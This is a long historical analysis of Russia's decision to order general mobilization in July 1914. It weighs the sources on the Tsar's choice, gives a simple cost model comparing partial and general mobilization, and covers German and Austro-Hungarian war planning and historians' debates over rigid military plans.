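| Dobrorolskii, in Frantz's summary | Not given | Sazonov telephoned at about 1 p.m. |
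| Foreign Ministry diary, quoted by Павленко | 3 p.m. | After about an hour |
| Sazonov, in *Tsar and the War* | 3 p.m. | Not given |
| Paléologue | About 3 p.m. | "Exactly four o'clock" |

Four o'clock is the more likely time for the call. Sazonov had made his three o'clock appointment only that morning, and Shilling had lunched with him before it. But the last three accounts are not independent, because Sazonov was the source for two of them and almost certainly for the third, Paléologue's. Dobrorolskii, who was at the General Staff and wrote seven years later, may have confused this call with one from earlier in the day.

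If four o'clock is right, the general order went out only about two hours after the Tsar agreed to it. Collecting the ministers' signatures had taken most of the previous day, but by the 30th they knew what they were signing.

### Who could check the generals' claim

Nobody outside the General Staff was in a good position to check whether a partial mobilization would wreck a general one. Dobrorolskii's section held the mobilization tables. Danilov, the head of war planning, might have challenged him but held the same opinion. Sukhomlinov had the rank to demand a review, but he shared responsibility for the missing plan. Sazonov and Krivoshein had no technical knowledge. The 1912 debate had been about diplomacy, so the Tsar had learned nothing about timetables from it.

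Paléologue claims to have suggested one outside check, telling Basily that the Russian staff should take no step without consulting the French staff. French officers had studied Russia's railways for years and could have asked useful questions. But they were not neutral, as Basily had just implied when he asked whether it was not also in France's interest for Russia to be able to act promptly against Germany.

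In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, the historian Stephen Schuker argues that soldiers in France and Russia, unlike those in Germany, had little political power. The Tsar's refusals on the evening of 29 July and the following morning support this. The generals could not make Nicholas mobilize, and they needed Sazonov to get him to listen to them. But they controlled what everyone else knew about the army's options, and once Sazonov had accepted their account, he repeated it with his authority as foreign minister. Sazonov and the generals also agreed on a common position before telephoning the Tsar, which made him unlikely to hear any disagreement among them.

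Even outsiders could see that the Tsar was isolated. *Remembering World War I*, a centenary article in Artdaily, quotes the liberal journalist Mikhail Lemke as writing in his diary that "only the tsar, with his German origins, is against the war".

### Which options the Tsar heard about

In the surviving accounts, the advisers offered Nicholas a choice between partial and general mobilization, then told him that the partial one was unsafe. He could also have extended the Period Preparatory to War, or let the four districts call up their men but kept the trains from leaving. Or he could have kept the partial order for a day or two while Dobrorolskii's section worked out how to switch to the general one.

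Keeping the partial order a little longer deserved consideration, because switching plans on 31 July would still have done fairly little harm. In Basily's version of their argument, the officers left this out and said Russia would be helpless if Germany intervened "to-morrow".

Delay was a separate problem. Each day that the Warsaw and Vilna districts stayed on a peace footing would lengthen Germany's lead if it mobilized first, whether or not the other four districts had mobilized. An adviser could have told the Tsar that waiting a day would set back readiness on the German frontier by roughly a day, and left him to decide whether the telegrams to Berlin were worth the delay. As far as the accounts show, the advisers combined the two problems into one warning of catastrophe.

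Nicholas and Sazonov each had a diplomatic proposal that might have justified waiting. The Tsar's telegram of 29 July suggested sending the dispute to the Hague tribunal. According to Paléologue, Nicholas forgot to tell Sazonov about it, and the text turned up among his papers only in January 1915. Wilhelm never took up the idea. Sazonov gave Pourtalès a formula under which Russia would stop its preparations if Austria-Hungary recognized the dispute as a European question and dropped the demands that infringed Serbia's sovereignty. Paléologue puts this meeting at two o'clock on 30 July, which is hard to believe, because an hour later Sazonov was at Peterhof, some 30 kilometres from the capital. No account of the Peterhof audience mentions either man suggesting that Russia wait for an answer.

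### Whether the Tsar was misled

More seriously, Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich were accused of letting the general mobilization continue after the Tsar cancelled it, and of deceiving him about it. Dobrorolskii denied this, and Paléologue lends him some support by also reporting that the cancellation took effect.

The Tsar heard the truth about the missing plan, although Yanushkevich had weakened his own credibility by endorsing partial mobilization on 24 July. But the generals and Sazonov presented it as equally certain that Germany would fight whatever Russia did and that there was no time left to find out. Both claims were political judgements. Dale Copeland, another contributor to the forum, argues that Russia mobilized because its leaders thought war was only days away. This fits Sazonov's arguments at the audience, where he talked mostly about German intentions. The advice was one-sided,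 but Sazonov seems to have believed what he told the Tsar.

Sazonov did not hide the main risk of general mobilization either. The British ambassador had warned him on 25 July that Germany would probably respond to a Russian mobilization by declaring war at once, and according to the diary, the Tsar himself saw that his order might bring war closer. Both men apparently still hoped that the army could mobilize and then wait. On 31 July the Tsar gave Wilhelm his word that Russian troops would not attack while talks with Austria-Hungary continued, and Sazonov assured Pourtalès that Russia would do nothing irreparable. McMeekin therefore goes too far when he writes that Nicholas knew the order meant war.

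### Why the partial order did not last

Nicholas chose a partial mobilization even though the army had no plan ready for one, and the order was sent out. But to keep to it, he had to defend the decision again every few hours against advisers who all thought it dangerous, and none of them was working to make it safer. With a tested plan, at least one officer could have told him how long he could safely wait.

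The Tsar's advisers made sure he could not revisit the general order in the same way. When Sazonov telephoned Yanushkevich with the Tsar's consent, he told him to give his orders and then "disappear for the whole day". In another version, Sazonov told him he could now smash his telephone. By the next day, Nicholas and Sazonov were using the technical argument to protect the new decision. Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm that it was technically impossible to suspend Russia's preparations. That night, when Pourtalès begged Sazonov to demobilize, Sazonov replied that Russia could not do so without dislocating its whole military organization, and that the German General Staff could not deny this.

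## Whether a workable partial plan would have changed the outcome

If the General Staff had entered July 1914 with a tested timetable for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and a procedure for adding the other districts later, preventing a general war would still have required Nicholas to keep to that plan and Germany to stay out while he did. The quality of the plan mattered a good deal to the Tsar's choice but much less to Germany's, and in one respect a better plan might have made a German attack more likely.

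### When partial mobilization was the better choice

A small calculation gives an idea of how good the plan had to be. Let W be the cost to Russia of a general war, and D the extra loss if that war finds the army half reorganized. Let g be the chance of war after general mobilization and p the chance after partial mobilization. The expected cost of general mobilization is then gW. The expected cost of partial mobilization is p(W + D), because the disorder does serious harm only if war comes. Partial mobilization is better when

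p(W + D) < gW

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody in 1914 could have measured any of these quantities. The example sets the loss from war (W) at 100 and assumes that general mobilization makes war certain (g = 1), while partial mobilization leaves an 80 per cent chance of it (p = 0.8). If improvising a partial mobilization adds 30 to the loss when war comes (D), its expected loss is 0.8 × 130 = 104, against 100 for general mobilization, so general mobilization is the better choice. If a prepared plan cuts D to 10, the expected loss falls to 0.8 × 110 = 88, and partial mobilization is better. The two are equal when D = W(g/p − 1), which here is 25.

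| Chance of war after partial mobilization (p) | Partial is better if D is below | Most that a flawless plan (D = 0) could save |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 1 | Never better | 0 |

If p is close to g, a better plan makes little difference. The prepared plan was clearly worth using at p = 0.8, but at p = 0.95 its loss is 104.5, so general mobilization is again the better choice.

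On the evening of 29 July, Nicholas chose partial mobilization despite his generals' warnings about disorder. If he put D at 30, that choice was reasonable only if he thought the chance of war was below about 77 per cent (100 ÷ 130). By the next afternoon the argument was mostly about p, because Sazonov was insisting that Germany had already decided to fight. Anyone who believed that would have set p equal to g, and no timetable could then have made partial mobilization worthwhile.

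A tested plan would still have helped the Tsar hold out against general mobilization. He resisted Sazonov for about an hour with every adviser against him, and he might well have resisted longer if one general had told him that the partial order was safe. He would probably have kept that order for another day or two and watched what Germany did. Even the improvised mobilization would have done little harm in that time, however, because the harm stayed small until the trains began to leave. A proper plan would have helped most in the following week, if the crisis had lasted that long.

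Nicholas and Sazonov apparently hoped that the army could mobilize fully and then wait. In the model, the less dangerous they thought general mobilization was, the less disorder they had reason to accept in order to avoid it. If they put g at 0.9, the largest tolerable D at p = 0.8 falls from 25 to 12.5.

### Moltke's prediction

General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, thought that even a partial Russian mobilization would force Germany to mobilize. He explained why in a memorandum dated 28 July, which the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, received on the 29th. Austria-Hungary had mobilized about half its army, for use against Serbia. If Russia mobilized its southern districts, Austria-Hungary could not safely continue into Serbia without calling up the other half. Moltke thought a clash with Russia would then be unavoidable, and Germany would have to mobilize to support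 its ally. Russia would then mobilize its remaining districts and claim that Germany had attacked it. According to *The First World War*, Moltke advised the chancellor on the 29th that mobilization by Germany and Austria-Hungary would make French involvement inevitable.

This argument doesn't depend on how well the Russian trains ran, because Moltke's concern was that Russia would have a mobilized army opposite Galicia. A workable plan would have put that army there sooner and in better order, giving Austria-Hungary more reason to call up the rest of its troops. A plan that lowered D might therefore also have raised p.

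Moltke was right about Vienna's reaction. Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, thought Austria-Hungary and Germany had to answer Russia's partial mobilization with full mobilization. Moltke's next claim, that the mobilized Austro-Hungarian and Russian armies would unavoidably clash, is doubtful. In the winter of 1912–13 the two countries had faced each other across the Galician frontier for months with reinforced armies, and neither attacked. But Austria-Hungary was not fighting Serbia then, and Moltke was less patient in 1914.

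German diplomats were less consistent. On 27 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told the British ambassador that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only in the south. Two days later Jagow told the Russians that a mobilization against Austria-Hungary would bring serious measures against Germany too, so Germany would have to mobilize (Van Evera, 1984, *The Cult of the Offensive*).

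The four-district scheme would have fitted Jagow's first statement perfectly, but his second left no room for it.

### What Berlin could see

Even if German leaders had been willing to tolerate a mobilization in the south, they would have had to recognize it as such. *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* prints the reports that reached the German General Staff each day from 26 July and the conclusions it drew. The compilers wanted to show that Germany had been patient, but the reports are useful partly because some were wrong.

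On 26 July the German staff learned that troops all over European Russia were returning from summer camp to their garrisons. The next day three trains brought 300 infantrymen and a battery of guns to Wirballen, on the East Prussian border. By the 29th the Germans had heard of mines in the approaches to Riga, horse purchases across Russian Poland and reservists reporting for duty in several places. On the 30th they had reports that the Moscow, Odessa, Kiev and Warsaw districts were mobilizing. The partial mobilization did include Moscow, Odessa and Kiev, but it included Kazan rather than Warsaw.

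The ministers had left Warsaw out of the partial mobilization for Germany's sake, but Berlin heard that it was included. This mistake seriously weakens the case that a partial mobilization would have reassured Germany. The error was easy to make because the Period Preparatory to War had filled the Warsaw and Vilna districts with guards, horses and moving cavalry. An Austria-only plan would have had to keep those districts visibly quiet to be convincing, and Russian officers would have disliked giving up part of their head start against Germany.

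German intelligence could sometimes tell whether Russia had ordered mobilization on the German frontier. The German staff expected Russian frontier guards to withdraw inland when the order arrived. On 29 July, some guards who had withdrawn returned to their posts, and the staff correctly concluded that Russia had probably not yet given the order. Russian reservists were also still working in Silesian mines that day.

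Russian assurances did not help. At three in the afternoon of 29 July, Yanushkevich gave the German military attaché his solemn word that nobody had called up a single man or horse anywhere. The attaché had many reports to the contrary and took this as an attempt to mislead him. His suspicion was fair, even if the statement was close to literally true, because Yanushkevich already had a general mobilization order signed by the Tsar.

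Secrecy gained Russia little. Van Evera estimates that Berlin received its first reports of the preparatory measures within hours and had concluded by the afternoon of 27 July that they were under way. Berlin had reliable confirmation of the general mobilization at 11.45 a.m. on 31 July, less than 18 hours after the order.

### Whether Berlin was waiting for Russia

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war and were waiting for Russia to mobilize first, so that the German public would see the war as defensive and Britain might stay out. His follower Imanuel Geiss called the Russian mobilization a "technical blunder" because it gave Germany's leaders their pretext. German countermeasures fit this reading fairly well. The pamphlet lists preparations to flood two river valleys on 26 July, civilian guards on the railways on 27 July, and nothing on 28 July.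 The army recalled troops from their training grounds only on 29 July.

Marc Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, objects that Fischer ignores what the generals were reacting to. Moltke pressed for action because he was learning of Russian preparations that would undermine his plan to defeat France first. Trachtenberg also argues that German leaders had supported Austria-Hungary so firmly partly because they thought Russia was bluffing. On the night of 29 July, after learning of the partial mobilization, which Sazonov had announced before the telegrams went out, Bethmann changed course. At three in the morning he told Vienna that Germany must refuse to be dragged into a world war, and demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution.

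On this account partial mobilization did what Sazonov had hoped, except that it frightened Berlin instead of Vienna. Van Evera, by contrast, thinks Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of the partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, Russian general mobilization was enough to cause the war but was not necessary for it, and historians have overstated the importance of Russia's inflexible plans.

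The German government was divided, which makes the two readings easier to reconcile. On 30 July Bethmann was urging Vienna to negotiate while Moltke was urging it to mobilize, warning that every hour of delay made things worse. Bethmann may also have changed course because Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned on 29 July that Britain would probably not stay out of a continental war. *The First World War* treats this warning as a shock to the chancellor, and Van Evera thinks Germany's late peace efforts came from the loss of British neutrality. The warning and the news from Russia arrived so close together that it is hard to say how much Russia contributed to the change.

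Late on 30 July, Bethmann promised the generals a decision on the first step toward mobilization by noon the next day. Confirmation of Russia's general mobilization arrived fifteen minutes before that deadline. Without it, he would still have had to decide, but with a weaker case to put to the German public and to Britain. The war minister, Falkenhayn, had at one point seemed willing to let German mobilization follow Russia's by two or three days. Bethmann might therefore have won a short postponement.

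A long delay is harder to imagine. Germany had no partial plan either, and its army could not mobilize and then wait. The advance through Belgium depended on seizing the railway junction at Liège before the Belgians could prepare its defence, so the attack had to begin almost at once. Bethmann would therefore have had no intermediate step available, even if a good Russian plan had given the Tsar one.

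Two contributors to the forum, Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, would put p higher still. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a localized punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, the order of the mobilizations would have mattered little. Samuel Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, describes how belief in full German responsibility has weakened as historians have assigned more blame to Serbia, Russia and the other powers, although Germany remains central. This makes a p below 1 somewhat more plausible. Moltke's pressure and Berchtold's reaction still suggest a figure nearer 0.9 than 0.5, and at 0.9 only a very good plan would have been worth using.

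### What a few more days might have brought

The case for a partial plan is strongest if the extra time could have produced a settlement. On 29 July Grey told the Germans that mediation could secure every possible satisfaction for Austria-Hungary. Two days later he was ready to go further and say that if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thought this was skilful diplomacy but about a week too late, since Berlin was just then learning of Russia's general mobilization.

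Trachtenberg largely accepts that the general mobilization cut off a political process that might have succeeded, but he adds that the process existed only because war had become a real danger. Russian military measures had made Berlin interested in a settlement but had also given German generals a reason to strike, so a government could not have used such measures to encourage a settlement without risking an attack.

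No one had worked out what the settlement would contain, either. On 27 July Sazonov spoke to the German ambassador of building a "golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary and of teaching Serbia a lesson while sparing its sovereign rights. At about the same time he telegraphed Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. He may have been playing for time, or he may have meant both statements. Austria-Hungary wanted to break Serbia's power, and it is not obvious that any terms could have satisfied it while leaving Serbia sovereign. A few more days might have been enough to find out whether such terms existed, but probably not to agree on them.

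### Offensive doctrine and the value of a plan

Van Evera attributes both the missing plan and the fear of using one to a belief he calls the cult of the offensive. European officers thought that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways increasingly favoured defenders. If attacking is easy, a small lead in mobilization can decide a campaign. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory, and Bethmann feared losing East and West Prussia if Germany mobilized later than Russia.

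In the model, this belief raised both D and p. An army caught half reorganized faces disaster if attackers usually win, but if defenders usually win, it can hold its fortresses and rivers while the staff sorts out the trains. Had they expected defenders to win, German leaders would also have had less reason to fear Russia's growing army, and so less reason to fight in 1914. Van Evera concludes that without the cult, partial mobilization in the south would have been Russia's better option.

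Van Evera also suggests that Russian officers may have avoided preparing a partial plan because civilians might then have used it. This would explain why they did so little after 1912, but he admits there is little direct evidence and infers their reasons from their opinions on related subjects. The officers' belief that Germany would join any war against Austria-Hungary explains the missing plan well enough on its own.

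Two further objections weaken his argument without refuting it. Trachtenberg cites research showing that Moltke, the head of the German army, expected a long and exhausting war even against France alone, so he did not believe in easy conquest. The defender's advantage was also smaller in the east, where armies had more room to manoeuvre than in France. Within weeks of the war's start, the Russians had overrun much of Galicia and the Germans had destroyed a Russian army in East Prussia. A few days' disorder was therefore a real danger, though Russian generals exaggerated it.

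### How much the leaders understood

A better plan might have saved Russia's leaders from being trapped if they did not know what mobilization meant. Trachtenberg has long disputed the view that leaders were trapped in this way, notably in his essay *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argues that political leaders knew roughly what they were risking and took the risk on purpose, so military timetables did not force their decision.

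Much of the Russian evidence supports him. He argues in the forum by Jervis and colleagues that the Russians would not have tried to hide their early measures if they had thought them harmless. He also quotes a Russian document of November 1912 that recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. On 30 July 1914 the French advised Russia to claim that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them.

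Sazonov's grasp of the details was much weaker. According to Albertini, whom Van Evera follows here, he thought Russia could order a general mobilization without Germany learning of it at once. On the morning of 31 July the German ambassador astonished the Foreign Ministry by arriving with one of the red posters calling up reservists all over the capital. Sazonov knew that mobilizing might bring war, but he seems to have expected more time between the order and the German reply. A tested plan would probably have corrected this error, because someone would have had to tell him when the call-up would become public.

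### Waiting as a third course

Russia could also have waited to mobilize until Germany or Austria-Hungary moved against it. Turner argued that the mobilization order was unnecessary even on purely military grounds, and that haste was positively undesirable if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Austria-Hungary had begun mobilizing against Serbia on 28 July, so Conrad's fifth-day deadline for rerouting troops to Galicia fell on 1 August. If Russia had not mobilized before then, it might have faced a weaker army in Galicia.

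Waiting would have lost Russia some time against Germany. Van Evera estimates that governments in July 1914 usually detected secret mobilization within 6 to 18 hours and responded within one or two days. Russia expected to finish mobilizing one to three days after Germany if both started together. Starting a day or two later would have widened the gap to two to five days. France would have suffered much of the harm from this delay, as it would have from a disordered mobilization.

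Russian leaders feared a longer delay than this. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized troops in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and the army was determined to prevent a repeat. Sazonov later wrote that Germany could call up many reservists quietly by personal notice. These fears were reasonable for the first stages of a mobilization, but less so for the movement of whole armies by rail.

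The model can also cover waiting. Let w be the chance of war if Russia waits, L the added loss from starting late, and S the harm to Russia if there is no war but Austria-Hungary crushes Serbia. The expected loss from waiting is w(W + L) + (1 − w)S. With w = 0.6 and L = 10, the first term is 66, and if S is below 85, waiting is better than a general mobilization that makes war certain. With w = 0.9, the first term is 99, and S has to be below 10. The argument therefore depends again on German intentions, and also on how much Serbia was worth to Russia.

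The case for Russia waiting seems strongest on Fischer's view of Germany. If Germany wanted war but needed Russia to look like the aggressor, Russia could have denied it that pretext by not mobilizing. Germany could have attacked anyway, but Bethmann would have found it harder to unite the country, and Britain would have had a clearer reason to intervene. However, his warning of 29 July also covered Russian preparations short of mobilization, so Russia would have had to restrain those too.

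In *Shifting power, preventive logic, and the response of the target*, Jack Levy and William Mulligan raise the wider question of why Russia did not try to delay war in 1914. If Germany was tempted to fight before Russia grew stronger, Russia had every reason to wait, because its Great Programme would have strengthened the army by 1917. It had put off war before, over Bosnia in 1909 and over Serbia's demand for a port in 1912.

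Russia's leaders may have refused to back down because they no longer thought a concession would gain them time. Yanushkevich later said that Germany was longing for war because Russia's military programme was unfinished. If he was right, another concession would only have led to another crisis before 1917. Opinion at home also made retreat difficult. The historian Dominic Lieven, whom Trachtenberg cites, describes strong sympathy for the Slavs among the propertied classes on whom the regime relied, and Sazonov shared it. Sukhomlinov, the war minister, took a hard line in official meetings but informally let Sazonov know how weak the army was. Because he felt unable to say this openly, he was unlikely to argue for waiting.

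France was another obstacle. During the crisis Russia decided to advise the Serbs not to resist an Austrian invasion and to trust the great powers instead. This could have begun a policy of waiting, but the French president, Raymond Poincaré, saw it as an abdication and a black day for the alliance. Russian ministers had to consider that if they gave up Serbia to gain three years, France might be a less reliable ally during those years.

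These are good reasons for Russia not to have waited for years, but weaker reasons for refusing to wait until 2 or 3 August. Waiting that long would not have meant abandoning Serbia, whose army could hold out for some time, and it would have given Grey's proposals a chance to reach governments that had not yet mobilized against each other. The General Staff would not have needed to draw up a new timetable and could have kept Schedule 19 intact and ready to use.

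## How keeping one plan ready narrows a government's choices

The Tsar ended up with only one usable war plan because of a series of smaller decisions that officers and ministers made over several years. Nobody in St. Petersburg had decided that he should have only one. Most of the smaller decisions seemed sensible at the time, and general staffs in other countries made similar ones.

Planners usually prepare for the most dangerous war, because an army ready for that can perhaps manage a smaller one, but may not survive a great war if it has prepared only for a small one. Staff officers' time, railway money and stores then go to that case. Other plans get whatever is left, and they go out of date quickly because planning is slow. In *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014), the historian Günther Kronenbitter describes the yearly cycle in Austria-Hungary. The General Staff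 had to finish its deployment plans by the autumn and get the emperor's approval. Only then could railway officers start on the train timetables, which they had to finish by spring. A staff that skipped a year would have timetables for regiments that had since moved.

After a few such years, only the officers who maintain the main plan know what else the army could do. Ministers can ask them, but may not know what to ask, as happened to Sazonov on 24 July. When a crisis comes, the political leader can carry out the plan that is ready, improvise, or do nothing. If the officers warn that improvising would be disastrous, hardly anyone else knows enough to contradict them.

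### Ideas, drafts and ready options

People in a crisis tend to use the word "plan" for things that are at very different stages of preparation.

| Stage | What exists | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idea | An aim and a rough list of forces | Destinations, trains, supplies and orders | Russia's concentration against Austria-Hungary alone, July 1914 |
| Drafted plan | A written deployment, with forces and maps | Current timetables, and orders that units already hold | Germany's eastern deployment in 1913–14 |
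| Ready option | Orders, transport, people and supplies, all up to date | The leader's decision | Russia's Schedule 19 |

A few officers can draft a plan in a few weeks. Getting the plan ready to use involves the whole army and the railways, and much of that work recurs every year. Using a larger staff or software to draft plans faster does not shorten this preparation.

Parts of the same measure can also be at different stages of preparation. In Russia's partial mobilization of July 1914, the call-up was nearly a ready option, while moving the troops to the frontier was still an idea.

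### Levy on rigid plans and the reasons for them

Political scientists often cite 1914 as the classic case of military routine pulling governments into war. Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (*International Studies Quarterly*), separates the effects of a rigid plan in a crisis from the reasons the plan was rigid, two questions that people usually treat as one. Russia's rigid plan left it no middle course between doing nothing and mobilizing against Germany, while Germany's tied mobilization to an almost immediate attack.

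War plans may have been rigid for several reasons, which have different implications. Moving millions of men by rail was so complicated that any staff would have found late changes difficult. Officers may have liked a plan that left politicians little to decide. Doctrine may have ruled out alternatives that the railways would have allowed, or civilians may never have asked for any. The country's position may have been so bad that only one plan seemed to offer a chance of winning.

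A rigid war plan deserves little of the blame for a war if the reason for its rigidity would have led to war anyway. If a government has decided that any war with Russia must start with an attack on France, a timetable that allows only that attack carries out the policy, and a more flexible timetable would probably have led to the same war. But if the government would have preferred to fight Russia alone, or not to fight, and the timetable prevented it, the timetable was a cause in its own right. Levy accepts that rigid routines can contribute to war but gives them limited weight by themselves, because their effect depends on political aims and strategic conditions.

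For Russia, this distinction suggests that the missing plan mattered less than the officers' belief about Germany. Even a good partial plan would have looked useless to anyone who was sure that Germany would fight.

The missing plan still had some effect of its own, because it gave the officers a technical argument for general mobilization that no minister could dispute. But that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the officers' belief about Germany, which was also the main reason they had never written the plan.

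### Snyder on why staffs prefer large offensives

In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, the American political scientist Snyder (1984) argues that militaries tend to prefer offensive plans even where defence would serve the country better, and that they get their way when civilians do not restrain them.

Part of his explanation is that attacking reduces uncertainty. An attacking army chooses the time and place of the first battles, so its staff can plan the opening weeks in advance, while a defending army has to wait and respond, which makes a detailed timetable less useful. Offensives also require bigger forces and budgets, and a quick, decisive victory brings an army more prestige than a successful defence does. Officers have more control in an all-out campaign because politicians can give the order and leave the rest to them, whereas a limited war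 gives politicians a reason to intervene at every stage to decide whether to stop, negotiate or go further. Officers also spend their careers studying threats, which can easily lead them to think that war is inevitable and that it would be better to fight it soon.

On this account, a partial mobilization is unattractive to plan because it holds back much of the army, leaves the first move to the enemy, and keeps the diplomats involved throughout. Danilov's complaint that it would bring hesitation into work that had to be exact fits Snyder's description well.

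Some of the arguments for attacking were poor enough to suggest that officers had started from the conclusion. Van Evera quotes a calculation by the French general Ferdinand Foch that was meant to show that better firearms always helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch left out that the attackers are walking across open ground while the defenders lie in a trench.

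Germany's history only partly supports Snyder's argument. In the 1870s and 1880s the elder Moltke, uncle of the Moltke who was chief of staff in 1914, planned to divide the army in a two-front war, defending against France and making limited attacks on Russia. Gerhard Gross describes this plan in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues. It came from the same General Staff, with much the same institutional interests, so those interests alone cannot explain the later plans. Gross thinks the later plans followed from Germany's worsening position, with fewer troops than its enemies and no prospect of winning a long war. But he comes close to Snyder's argument when he observes that the generals never told the government that a two-front war was hopeless and that it needed a different foreign policy, because this would have put the army's own standing in question.

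*Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein 2021) shows that German officers disagreed about how long the next war would last, and that the younger Moltke came to expect a long one. None of them disputed that it should open with a powerful offensive, so belief in a short war does not explain the preference either.

### Germany's lapsed eastern plan

For several years before 1913 the German General Staff prepared a second deployment, which would have sent most of the army against Russia, but Moltke then dropped it. In the schedule for 1913–14, which Ehlert and colleagues print, his staff wrote that it had prepared only one deployment for the main forces, against France. This deployment assigned 23 army corps and 11 reserve corps to the west, and three army corps and one reserve corps to the east. The eastern deployment remained as a study, with its own map.

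Moltke dropped the eastern option partly because he thought France was very unlikely to stand aside from a Russo-German war. The Russian army might also retreat into the interior, and the Germans would then have marched a long way without a decisive battle. Kronenbitter finds the decision "hardly dramatic", partly because the staff had only recently added the option. Stein points out that politicians explicitly approved the army's planning, although it meant Germany could no longer fight Russia without first fighting France.

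Like Dobrorolskii, the German staff ruled out partial mobilization. According to its schedule for 1914–15, Germany could mobilize only its whole force, because the preparations of all the corps were connected, and "partial mobilizations are impossible." If Russia declared war alone, German diplomats would have to make France declare its position so that the crisis matched the plan. On 31 July 1914 the German government asked France whether it would stay neutral and gave it 18 hours to answer.

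The western plan allowed some changes. If the first raid on Liège failed, the army could try a second with stronger forces or begin a siege. If Russia stayed neutral, the Eighth Army, in the east, could join the attack on France. The German planners had considered many things that might go wrong in a war with France, and the Russians had considered where to send the four corps at Brest, but both had fixed the choice of enemies.

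On the evening of 1 August, just after Emperor Wilhelm had ordered mobilization, a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, suggesting that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war. Wilhelm was delighted and wanted to send the whole army east. In the best-known version of Moltke's reply, given by the popular history site HistoryNet, he said that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that the result would be "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies. He added that the arrangements had taken a year to complete and he could not alter them. Wilhelm answered that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

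The two men also quarrelled over Luxembourg, where the 16th Division was about to seize the railways. Moltke refused to stop it. According to Dieter Storz, another historian in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, he thought the troops would take a cancelled order as a sign of uncertainty. In Papers Past's *1914 Recalled*, a newspaper account that seems to date from 1921, the emperor then bypassed Moltke and ordered the army to halt before the frontier.

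Moltke was right that no eastern plan was ready, but his claim that the army could not change direction at all is more doubtful. The first day of mobilization was 2 August, and the main movement to the frontier would not begin for several days, so a switch at that point would have caused much less disorder than one a week later. In 1925 General Hermann von Staabs, a railway specialist, published calculations meant to show that Germany could have moved four of its armies east. HistoryNet uses them to argue that Moltke misled the emperor. However, Staabs was defending the reputation of the railway service, and he had years to solve a problem that Moltke would have had to solve in days. Besides trains, the armies would have needed food, ammunition and hospitals in the east. Still, Staabs's figures suggest that Moltke, like the Russian generals, described something difficult and risky as if it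 were impossible.

Later that night, King George V's reply made clear that Lichnowsky had misunderstood the British, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked. If an eastern plan had been ready, the emperor might have started it because of this mistake, and his army would have been moving away from France, which was already mobilizing. The lack of a plan protected Germany from a bad decision that evening, but over the previous week it had left German leaders with no way to fight Russia alone. They could answer a quarrel in the Balkans only by invading Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war.

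### Austria-Hungary's two plans

Austria-Hungary tried harder than any other great power to keep its choices open. Conrad, its Chief of the General Staff, had to consider Italy, Serbia and Russia as possible enemies. He wrote in June 1909 that the staff could not prepare a complete plan for every combination and should instead work out the most likely cases and make the plans adaptable.

The number of possible wars rises quickly with the number of possible enemies. Three possible enemies give seven possible wars: three against one enemy, three against two, and one against all three. A smaller war could also grow into a larger one in twelve ways, and each would need its own procedure for adding the new front. With four enemies, there are 15 possible wars and 50 ways for a war to grow.

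| Possible enemies | Possible wars | Ways for one to grow into a larger one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 50 |

Russia's western frontier belongs in the first row. The General Staff would have needed to prepare for only two cases there, a war with Austria-Hungary that spread to Germany or a war with Germany that spread to Austria-Hungary, and ministers were interested in only one. Russia had other possible enemies, including the Ottoman Empire and Japan, but lack of staff time is still a weaker excuse for the Russians than it would have been for Conrad.

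Conrad's solution was to divide the army into three groups. A small one would guard the Balkan frontier in any war. A much larger one, the A Echelon, would go to Galicia if Russia fought. The B Echelon, of about a dozen divisions, could go to either front. It would travel after the A Echelon, so that the government had until Conrad's fifth-day deadline to find out which war it was in.

Even if everything worked, this flexibility meant that in a war against Russia the B Echelon would reach Galicia later than it needed to, because the staff had delayed it on purpose. Kronenbitter describes the plans as flexible about which war to fight but rigid in their groups and deadlines.

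In July 1914 the system failed. Austria-Hungary began mobilizing against Serbia on 28 July and sent the B Echelon, which formed most of the Second Army, toward the Balkans. Russia ordered general mobilization two days later, and Vienna knew of it on 31 July, before the fifth day had passed. In theory, Conrad could still redirect the troops, but his railway officers told him that turning the trains around would cause chaos. He let the trains continue to the Serbian frontier and had the army load again there for Galicia. Some units stayed long enough to be drawn into the fighting in Serbia, and most of the rest reached Galicia only in late August and early September, when the battle there was already going badly. The reference site WWI Today links the shift to a German request for help against Russia and calls the results disastrous.

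Historians disagree over whom to blame. Conrad had wanted to attack Serbia for years, and he may have sent the B Echelon south in the hope that Russia would not fight, although the Russian partial mobilization was a strong hint that it would. Kronenbitter writes that the politicians preferred to wait before turning the army northeast, and that this was compatible with the deadline only at extreme risk, which Conrad accepted. Conrad also only partly controlled how the railway officers carried out his plans, and few people outside the staff knew how serious the problems were until the war started.

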